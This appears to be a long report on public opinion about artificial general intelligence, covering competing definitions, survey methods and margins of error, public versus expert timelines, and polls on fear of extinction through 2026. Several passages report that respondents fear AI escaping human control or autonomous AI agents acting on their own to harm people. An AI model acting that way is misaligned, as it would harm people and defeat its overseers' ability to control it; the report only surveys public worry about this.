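# Public opinion on artificial general intelligence and the credibility of those who argue for it

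## What AGI means, who argues for it, and how opinion is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all trying to build machines that match human experts, and some want to go beyond that.

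People who predicted AGI used to expect ridicule. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, who worked on the idea through the lean 1990s, as saying "people thought you were a nutcase". The president of OpenAI now makes much the same prediction at a product launch, and a good part of the public takes at least some of it seriously. Researchers can use surveys to study how large that part is and what makes the speakers seem believable or absurd.

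In late 2026 the public can judge claims about AGI against models it can use. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates a computer, writes software and solves research-level mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that challenge professional mathematicians. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Within days OpenAI also put forward a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and check it. Astra does less well when users need reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), on a Chinese business site, reports that Astra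 can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

### One term, many definitions

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military automation, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers needed a title for a book. According to Huxiu, they wanted a name for the field's original ambition because "artificial intelligence" could by then mean a spam filter. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud.

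AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores machines from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. Google DeepMind defines levels of AGI, summarized in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

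A system can pass one of these tests and fail the next. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that more evidence about what machines can do will not settle the dispute, because the parties already agree on much of that evidence and disagree about what counts as AGI. Part of the confusion comes from conflating how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that the first large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were general although barely articulate, and that AGI therefore arrived years ago. Many people who say "AGI" today mean something closer to superintelligence or consciousness.

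Pollsters still have to pick a wording. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence". Their definition, as quoted in *High-level machine intelligence*, was machines able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Taken literally, this is an odd standard, because the median human cannot remove an appendix or draft a contract, so a machine could meet it in skilled work while being worse than any professional.

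Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 US adults and is on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. It defined "Expert-level AI" as a system that must "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", and gave examples such as diagnosing patients as well as a specialist or running a company's strategy for years on its own. "Superhuman AI" had to exceed the best human performance at virtually every cognitive task. Its description added that many AI researchers think the step from expert to superhuman could take months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks", so respondents had read a short briefing as well as a definition before they answered. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, by contrast, asked about AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence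 without defining any of them, so that answers would reflect whatever the words already meant to people.

It is hard to say how much this affects the results. AI researchers answered a similar survey in 2016 under a much stricter definition, machines better than all humans at all tasks, and gave later dates than the public. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that the definitions might explain some of the gap but probably not most of it, since a pilot survey had given ordinary Americans the experts' definition and got similar answers. But the pilot wording printed in *High-level machine intelligence* describes a computer with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is much easier to satisfy than the experts' definition. That makes the pilot weak evidence for Zhang's view, though the size of the gap is still a fair argument for it.

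In September 2026, a US executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order gives the new term the old legal definition, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to include spam filters. An American who hears "superintelligence" from a pollster may now think of a mind beyond any human's, of ordinary AI, or of Donald Trump, who called people who keep using the old term "the enemy".

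### Proponents and sceptics

An AGI proponent is anyone who maintains in public that AGI is achievable, usually soon. The label covers people who want opposite things.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both statements and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test.

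Others warn about AGI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part in the discussion that produced the name and later became known for fearing the technology. The same person can both make promises about AGI and warn about it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Forecasters try to predict when it will arrive. Bostrom's paper made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses as one of its sources on public and expert opinion.

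People with no professional knowledge of AI have reasons to respond differently to each of these speakers. Brockman has seen systems that outsiders have not, but he also has a product to sell. A researcher who warns that the field's work may end in disaster appears to speak against their own interest, which should make them more credible, but their message is stranger and harder to accept. A forecaster who names a year makes a claim that anyone can check, and risks ridicule if the year passes without the event. All this is conjecture until someone tests it on real audiences.

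The sceptics are at least as mixed. Some think AGI is far off, or that machines cannot have general intelligence at all. Others dispute only that it has arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks the question cannot be answered yet because there is no stable definition, and asks why economic value should mark the threshold of intelligence.

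Other critics argue that talk of AGI distracts from the harms AI does now. Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that men who worry about human-level AI have the privilege of not facing problems such as biased algorithms. (In the 2018 survey, women supported building high-level machine intelligence less than men did, which suggests that the worry is not mainly male.) *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that researchers should drop the goal altogether. These critics may still think AGI is possible, so a poll question about whether it will arrive would not identify them.

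### Plausible, credible, important

People may be unmoved by a prediction of AGI for several reasons. They may think it can't come true, whoever makes it. They may think it could come true but consider the person making it ignorant or dishonest. Or they may accept it but care more about other things, such as paying the rent. A campaign that improves the plausibility of the prediction, the credibility of the speaker or the perceived importance of the issue may not improve the other two. For example, arguing that AGI is near doesn't help with listeners who already agree but have other worries.

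Pollsters can measure expectations, trust and attention separately. Bryson Gillette asked when people expected advanced AI, whom they trusted for guidance on its safety, and how often they had thought about its long-term effects. Among the respondents who knew least about what AI can do, 70% said those effects concerned them, although this group was more likely than other adults never to have thought much about them. People may express concern when asked about an issue they have rarely considered. Researchers use the word salience for how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues, and a question about AI alone cannot measure it.

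### How pollsters measure opinion

A poll uses the answers of about a thousand people to estimate what millions think, and its accuracy depends heavily on how those people were chosen. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when a firm draws addresses at random. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, often for small rewards. Good firms set quotas or weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, sex, education and other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, people who enjoy filling in online forms may well be more comfortable with technology than neighbours of the same age and schooling.

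*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers recruited people for studies of opinion on AI between 2014 and 2023. Of 112 studies, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or adjustments, and 43% recruited whoever was available online. Even a large sample can be unrepresentative. One survey in the Stanford report reached 48,340 people in 47 countries, but its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated.

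For a random sample, the margin of error describes how far chance alone may have pushed the result. At the usual 95% confidence level the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of respondents and p the share who gave the answer. With 1,000 respondents split evenly, p is 0.5, the square root of 0.25/1,000 is about 0.016, and the margin comes to 0.031, or roughly 3 percentage points. If half of such a sample expects AGI within ten years, the interval runs from 47% to 53%. Were pollsters to repeat the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true figure.

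Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. The margin is about 6 points for a subgroup of 250 and more than 4 points for the change between two polls of 1,000, so a rise from 50% to 53% in a year may be only sampling error. Bryson Gillette's stated margin of 2.2 points is what the formula gives for a purely random sample of 2,000 people. The firm recruited partly through a panel and weighted the answers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

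Some respondents are also joking, hurrying or bluffing. The Pew Research Center found that 4 to 7% of people in opt-in polls give bogus answers, which are systematically biased towards the positive. Ipsos regularly asks about a politician who does not exist. Dreksler and colleagues note that in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. When 5% of a sample reports a startling belief about AI, it is possible that almost none of them hold it.

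The bluffers are an extreme case of people giving non-attitudes, which are common. A non-attitude is an answer that a person makes up on the spot, having had no opinion before the question. One view in political science is that people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, so a film they saw last week or the previous question would affect the result. A "don't know" option lets people decline to answer, but only 11% of the survey questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database had one. The temptation to improvise must be strong on AGI, a subject remote from most people's lives.

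Selective reporting can mislead even when the poll is sound. In a British survey by the Office for National Statistics, 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, and 14% saw more benefits than risks. A headline that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would be accurate, but it would leave out the largest group, the 43% who answered that risks and benefits were equal.

No poll of this kind shows what causes an opinion. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 77% of people who knew a lot about current AI called loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who knew little. Learning about AI may make people worry, worried people may read more about it, or education may drive both. A survey experiment can distinguish these explanations because the researcher randomly assigns what people read, for example giving one group an article about AI and another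 an article about something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, schooling, temperament and everything else, within the margin of error, so a difference in their answers must come from the text. The experiment measures the effect on people who had to read the article, usually minutes after they finished it. It would take another study to find out whether they would have opened it at home or would remember it a month later.

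## Whether people think AGI will come, and when

Expecting AGI and fearing AI do not always go together. In 1970 Robert Lee published one of the first surveys of what Americans thought about computers, and found two largely independent ideas in their answers. One was that the computer is a useful tool, and the other, which Lee named the "awesome thinking machine", was that it is something like a mind.

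Rethink Priorities, a research organization, also found that many people expect AI to surpass human intelligence but worry little about it. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. It estimated that 67% of the population thought this at least moderately likely, and 15% not at all likely. Yet 72% worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry much better than believing in smarter-than-human AI did. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would overtake people, but also more in favour of pausing AI research. Polls about fear of AI are therefore a poor measure of whether people believe it will surpass them.

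### Earlier dates than the experts gave

In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked their 2,000 respondents how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. They told respondents to ignore jobs that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. A quarter of respondents put the chance for 2028 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 70% or more. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering gave similar figures for the first two dates, but only 73% for 2068.

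Zhang and Dafoe compared the public with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2016. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every year in between, then averaged the curves. The public's average reached 50% in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061.

Toby Walsh found a smaller gap in the same direction. The median expert in his study gave an even chance by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, who are probably more interested in the subject than most people. Experts of the time also disagreed with each other. Those in a 2014 poll by Müller and Bostrom put the even chance between 2040 and 2050. The public in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave an earlier date than any of these groups.

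Americans gave the earliest dates of all in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. The Sentience Institute asked them when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive, without defining any of the terms. The median answers were 2 years for AGI, or 2025 if taken literally, and 5 years for each of the others. Almost everyone who had studied the question expected AGI later. At the end of 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected it in 2032. AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

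### Company staff expect more than the public

By 2026 there was a large gap in the other direction, at least between the public and people who build AI. In August, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which published the study, mostly the same questions. They listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert. The question was about technical ability, regardless of whether any employer would use it.

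The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the employees expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

The 39% excludes members of the public who answered "don't know". According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), they made up between 12 and 21% of the public sample, depending on the question. Including them lowers the figure to between 31 and 34%. The employees had no "don't know" option, although they could skip questions. The public sample also came from an opt-in online panel, so it excluded people who don't use the internet.

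The pollsters repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, and the 39% rose to 44%. This may be because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and its Navier–Stokes solution in the meantime. But answers to this question changed more than answers to any other they repeated, and the largest of many changes is usually partly due to chance.

A Nobel-level discovery is also a strange test for AGI, because a machine might make one in chemistry and still be unable to run a small office. The questions about people's own jobs come closer to OpenAI's definition, which is about most economically valuable work. More than half of the employees thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of what they do now, compared with 5% of American workers. On average, the employees thought AI could cover 75% of their working hours by then, and the workers 28%.

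Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the public said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. This suggests that the groups reason similarly about the economy but disagree about what AI can do. Selection probably matters too, because someone who expects little from AI is unlikely to take a job at Anthropic. Anthropic's employees also have a financial and social stake in its success.

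Other experts expect AGI much later than Anthropic's staff do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events.

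The institute's experts had also been cautious in 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that they gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario in which, by about 2030, AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. That same year Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. (How well such forecasts have done is a matter for a later section.)

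The public expects AGI sooner than published researchers did in 2016, but a comparison with the people who run AI companies would show the opposite. Reports that "experts" expect AGI in four years refer to different people than reports that they expect it in twenty-five.

### Doubts about particular abilities

Many people who give early dates for AGI must also doubt that AI can do various jobs well, because both answers are so common. In 2026 YouGov asked Americans whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports that 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. So 58% believe AI already thinks at least as well as the average person, which would be most of the way to AGI under some definitions.

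People are much less impressed by AI when the question names a profession. In another survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, Americans compared AI with people in various professions.

| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
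| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

Translation is the only one of these at which a clear plurality thinks AI is better. Professionals are a higher standard than the average person, so some drop is reasonable. The ranking also makes sense, since people trust AI most with text and least with work that involves a body or a relationship.

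*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey in which respondents were asked about all jobs at once, and most said no. The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, first online and then on paper. About a quarter (1,026 people) replied, and people interested in AI may have been more willing to. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes chose a period, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

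To measure expectations of AGI, the researchers asked about computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28% expected this to happen, and about 13% expected it within ten years. By contrast, 83% expected major medical breakthroughs from AI, and 57% expected them within ten years. The Swedish public evidently expects AI to achieve a great deal without becoming a general replacement for people.

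More respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected machines able to do every job. It seems unlikely that many had worked out a view of the future in which both answers made sense, although the two are compatible, since a superintelligence might be unable to do some physical jobs, such as cutting hair.

Mathematics is one area where doubts about AI can be checked. On November 21, 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. AI had already been doing this for about six months. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear in mid-May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence.

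By early August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major mathematical problems. One was to construct the first known non-sofic group. Gowers (2026), a leading mathematician, describes this in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* as among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Another was a problem in combinatorics that Gowers had not necessarily expected to live to see solved. Gowers still did not think language models were better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics.

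Someone who answers "no" to YouGov may therefore not be making a forecast. They may have missed the news, or they may read "can't" to mean problems that no human could ever solve, which nobody knows how to identify. Answering "no" does not necessarily conflict with expecting AGI soon, because the respondent may be unaware of recent developments.

### Where the early dates come from

Several things could explain why people give early dates for AGI yet doubt much of what it would involve. They may not know what the term means, may be making up answers, may think AGI is roughly what a chatbot already is, or may really expect it soon. The evidence supports each explanation to some extent.

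The wording of a question can change even experts' forecasts by decades. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, and an even chance of all occupations being fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. That is about twice the gap between the public and the researchers in Zhang and Dafoe's comparison, so differences in wording could in principle account for the whole public-researcher gap.

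Lay people may consider definitions less carefully, though. In Zhang and Dafoe's pilot, which asked about a machine with the intelligence of an average human, the median respondent gave a 44% chance by 2027. In the main survey, which set a harder standard, the median was 54% by 2028. If people had weighed the definitions carefully, the easier standard should have produced the higher figure. This is only weak evidence, because the pilot used a different sample a year earlier.

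The answer options also affect the results. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance could tell Rethink Priorities that it is "moderately likely", but would have to tell the Swedish researchers that it will not happen, and would then be counted under "never". So the gap between the 72% of Swedes in that category and the 15% of Americans who thought smarter-than-human AI "not at all likely" may be smaller than it looks. The two surveys also asked substantively different questions, in different countries.

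The best explanation of the 2023 American dates is that the survey left its terms undefined. Respondents expected AGI to arrive three years before human-level AI, although by most definitions AGI is at least human-level. They probably had something weaker in mind, and ChatGPT was the obvious candidate. About one in five American adults that year believed that some AI systems were already sentient, so many may well have thought that a general intelligence was nearly finished. If so, they could consistently expect AGI within two years and refuse to see an AI therapist. But ChatGPT cannot explain why respondents also gave early dates in 2018, four years before it came out.

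Non-attitudes are harder to rule out. Rethink Priorities warns that its questions may have produced "pseudo-opinions", because the subject was new to most respondents. The median for 2028 in Zhang and Dafoe's survey was 54%, and an answer near 50% may be either a forecast or a way of saying "no idea". Answers to YouGov's questions comparing AI with different kinds of people also look partly improvised. Respondents who thought that AI thinks better than the average person outnumbered those who thought it thinks worse by 4 points. The lead was 1 point for the average college professor and 45 points for the average toddler. Respondents distinguished toddlers from adults, but when comparing AI with adults they seem to have been rating AI in general.

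Anthropic's results were nearly the same in August and September, but that is weak evidence that individuals hold steady views on the date. If people answer at random, their errors cancel out in a large sample, so the average stays stable even if each person's answer changes. Only a second interview with the same people could show whether they would give the same dates.

The Swedish answers do not look like pure guesses. Among people who expected several of the developments, those who gave an early date for one tended to give early dates for the others. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest was between the dates for machines that can do all jobs and for uncontrollable superintelligence. However, a general feeling that AI is moving fast or slowly would explain this pattern at least as well as a considered view of each development.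 Education and gender had no significant relationship with the dates, and people who rated their knowledge of AI highly expected superintelligence slightly later.

In 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it would perceive or feel things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The question is different from when AGI will arrive, but this is a rare survey that both researchers and the public answered. The median year for an even chance was 2050 in both groups, though a median can hide how divided the public is.

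Although the medians were equal, the public thought both extremes more likely than the researchers did. Its median estimate of the chance that such AI already existed was 5%, compared with the researchers' 1%, and its median estimate of the chance that such AI would never exist was 25%, compared with their 10%. Dreksler and colleagues think the dates may be too early because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". A survey on AGI that requires a year could therefore hide how divided the public is and make it seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

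The same study suggests why people might doubt that AI can do certain jobs while expecting it to be very intelligent. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that most researchers thought required it. So for many lay people, a machine could be more intelligent than any human and still be unfit for jobs that need feeling, and they may not consider this a gap in its intelligence.

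People may also know their own work better than other people's. One member of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, quoted by Gizmodo, said that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". If so, a nurse may easily imagine a machine that does most of the world's work, yet still list what it would get wrong on a ward. This explanation of the polls is untested, but it fits the small number of workers who expect AI to take over most of their own job.

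Most Americans probably believe, at least loosely, that machines will one day be more intelligent than people. The 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll is good evidence for this because the question didn't ask for a date or use a technical term. It is much less likely that many Americans hold a firm view about when this will happen, and the two-year median from 2023 should not count as a public forecast of AGI. Researchers could test how firm these views are by giving randomly chosen groups different definitions, or none, and asking the same people again a month later. If the dates barely moved with the definition but changed between interviews, most of the dates would be non-attitudes, meaning answers given without a real opinion.

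## How much people fear AGI, and how much it matters to them

Pollsters can gauge fear of AGI by measuring concern (how much people say a danger bothers them), judged probability (how likely they think it is to happen), or salience (how important they think it is compared with other issues). The same public can score high on concern, much lower on probability, and close to zero on salience.

Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone can consistently think extinction is unlikely and be very concerned about it, as they would be about boarding a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. The same person may still base their vote on other issues, such as the price of groceries.

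Most polls on the subject use the terms "AI", "advanced AI" or "future AI systems" rather than "AGI". Their questions about human extinction and loss of control come closest to what AGI proponents warn about.

### Fear of extinction since 2023

Pollsters have to repeat the same question to find out whether fear has grown. In April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In all, 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in a smaller YouGov sample that November. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

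These changes are too large to be sampling error. With samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a drop of more than about 3 points between the first poll and the one in late 2024, or a rise of more than about 4 points between then and June 2025.

So fear of extinction fell for more than a year while AI was improving, and then came back. The first figure may have been unusually high, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and the question followed two others that may have influenced the answers. But broader attitudes seem to have followed a similar path. Semafor reports that in polls by Bentley University and Gallup, Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then got worse. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026.

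By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to fear extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% three years later. Conservatives' concern barely changed, so any rise among Americans as a whole since 2023 came from liberals and perhaps moderates.

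### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Pollsters were asking about it within days.

The firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Some of the 17% may not expect AI to destroy humanity, since a person can be almost certain that something could happen without thinking it will.

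At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Some of the 73% may therefore fear for human survival without expecting any machine to escape control, for example because they fear that a terrorist will use AI to build a weapon. The question about which worried people more does not show how many fear both. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans do worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

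Many people who are worried are also hopeful. The same CBS News poll found optimism about scientific advances from AI. A CNN poll that month, as described in News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026), divided respondents into 75% who were concerned and 25% who were hopeful, with no category for people who were both.

None of these results alone shows that the warnings frightened anyone, because a single poll cannot measure change. Where earlier figures exist, they suggest that general attitudes hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described the March figure as an increase of 11 points since the previous April, so most of the change came well before the resignation.

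Opinion on the pace of development was just as steady. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization. The poll used a probability-based panel, so it deserves more weight than most. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. In February, 63% had answered "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", while almost all of AP-NORC's chose one of the three answers above. In a YouGov poll in May, the figure was 71%.

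However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found growing concern in a poll for the *Economist* of September 18–21. Both findings could be true if the warnings made people who already thought AI was moving too fast more anxious, without changing anyone's mind about the pace.

Most people want AI companies to slow down, but how many want them to stop depends on what other options the poll offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. In the 2025 survey that the Future of Life Institute published, just under two thirds supported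 an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe, but respondents had first read about extreme risks, and they could support a pause without rejecting a milder policy. Many people who would otherwise back a pause probably choose a milder policy when a poll offers one.

### Republicans and Democrats

In 2023 Democrats and Republicans feared AI about equally. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reports a YouGov poll from that August in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. As late as October 2025, a Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern.

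The parties were still close together in the early summer of 2026. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. By the end of September, in the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. The two pollsters asked different questions, so part of the change may be artificial. But YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives, which used one question throughout, also shows the gap widening.

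The gap between the parties varies from poll to poll. In the *Economist* poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The two groups were equally likely to choose the most alarmed answer, "almost certain".

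Trump is an obvious explanation for the gap. He has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposes slowing down because of competition with China, and partisans often adopt their leaders' positions. Democrats may also trust the government less to handle any danger while Trump runs it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Still, that is a majority of both parties, and in the AP-NORC poll most people in both thought it important to keep AI under human control. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos in which most voters said so and wanted new regulations.

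Age has a less consistent effect. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and in the Bentley–Gallup polls nearly half of the under-30s thought AI did more harm than good. But in YouGov's early-summer poll, 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace of AI, compared with 18% of older adults.

### Britain and Sweden

Britons were also becoming more worried in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), YouGov asked Britons whether the end of all human life through AI was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. A person could call the prospect realistic and still give it little thought, so the British answers aren't comparable with the American ones on concern. A month later, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about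 AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week and that their concerns were mainly about privacy and trust.

When Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people in Sweden for a forecast, a third expected uncontrollable superintelligence. A year earlier, a smaller share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. This is weak evidence of a difference in national temperament, because people can expect to lose control of machines and still expect to survive.

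### Seven figures for one fear

American poll results vary so widely that a writer can find one to support almost any claim about public fear. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity someday. Android Central's headline, *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, left out "likely". Eight months later, the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction, and 27% thought it likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table also includes Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey.

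| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity someday | 53% |
| *The Argument* | June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
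| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The same within 10 years | 9% |
| *The Argument* | June 2026 | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |

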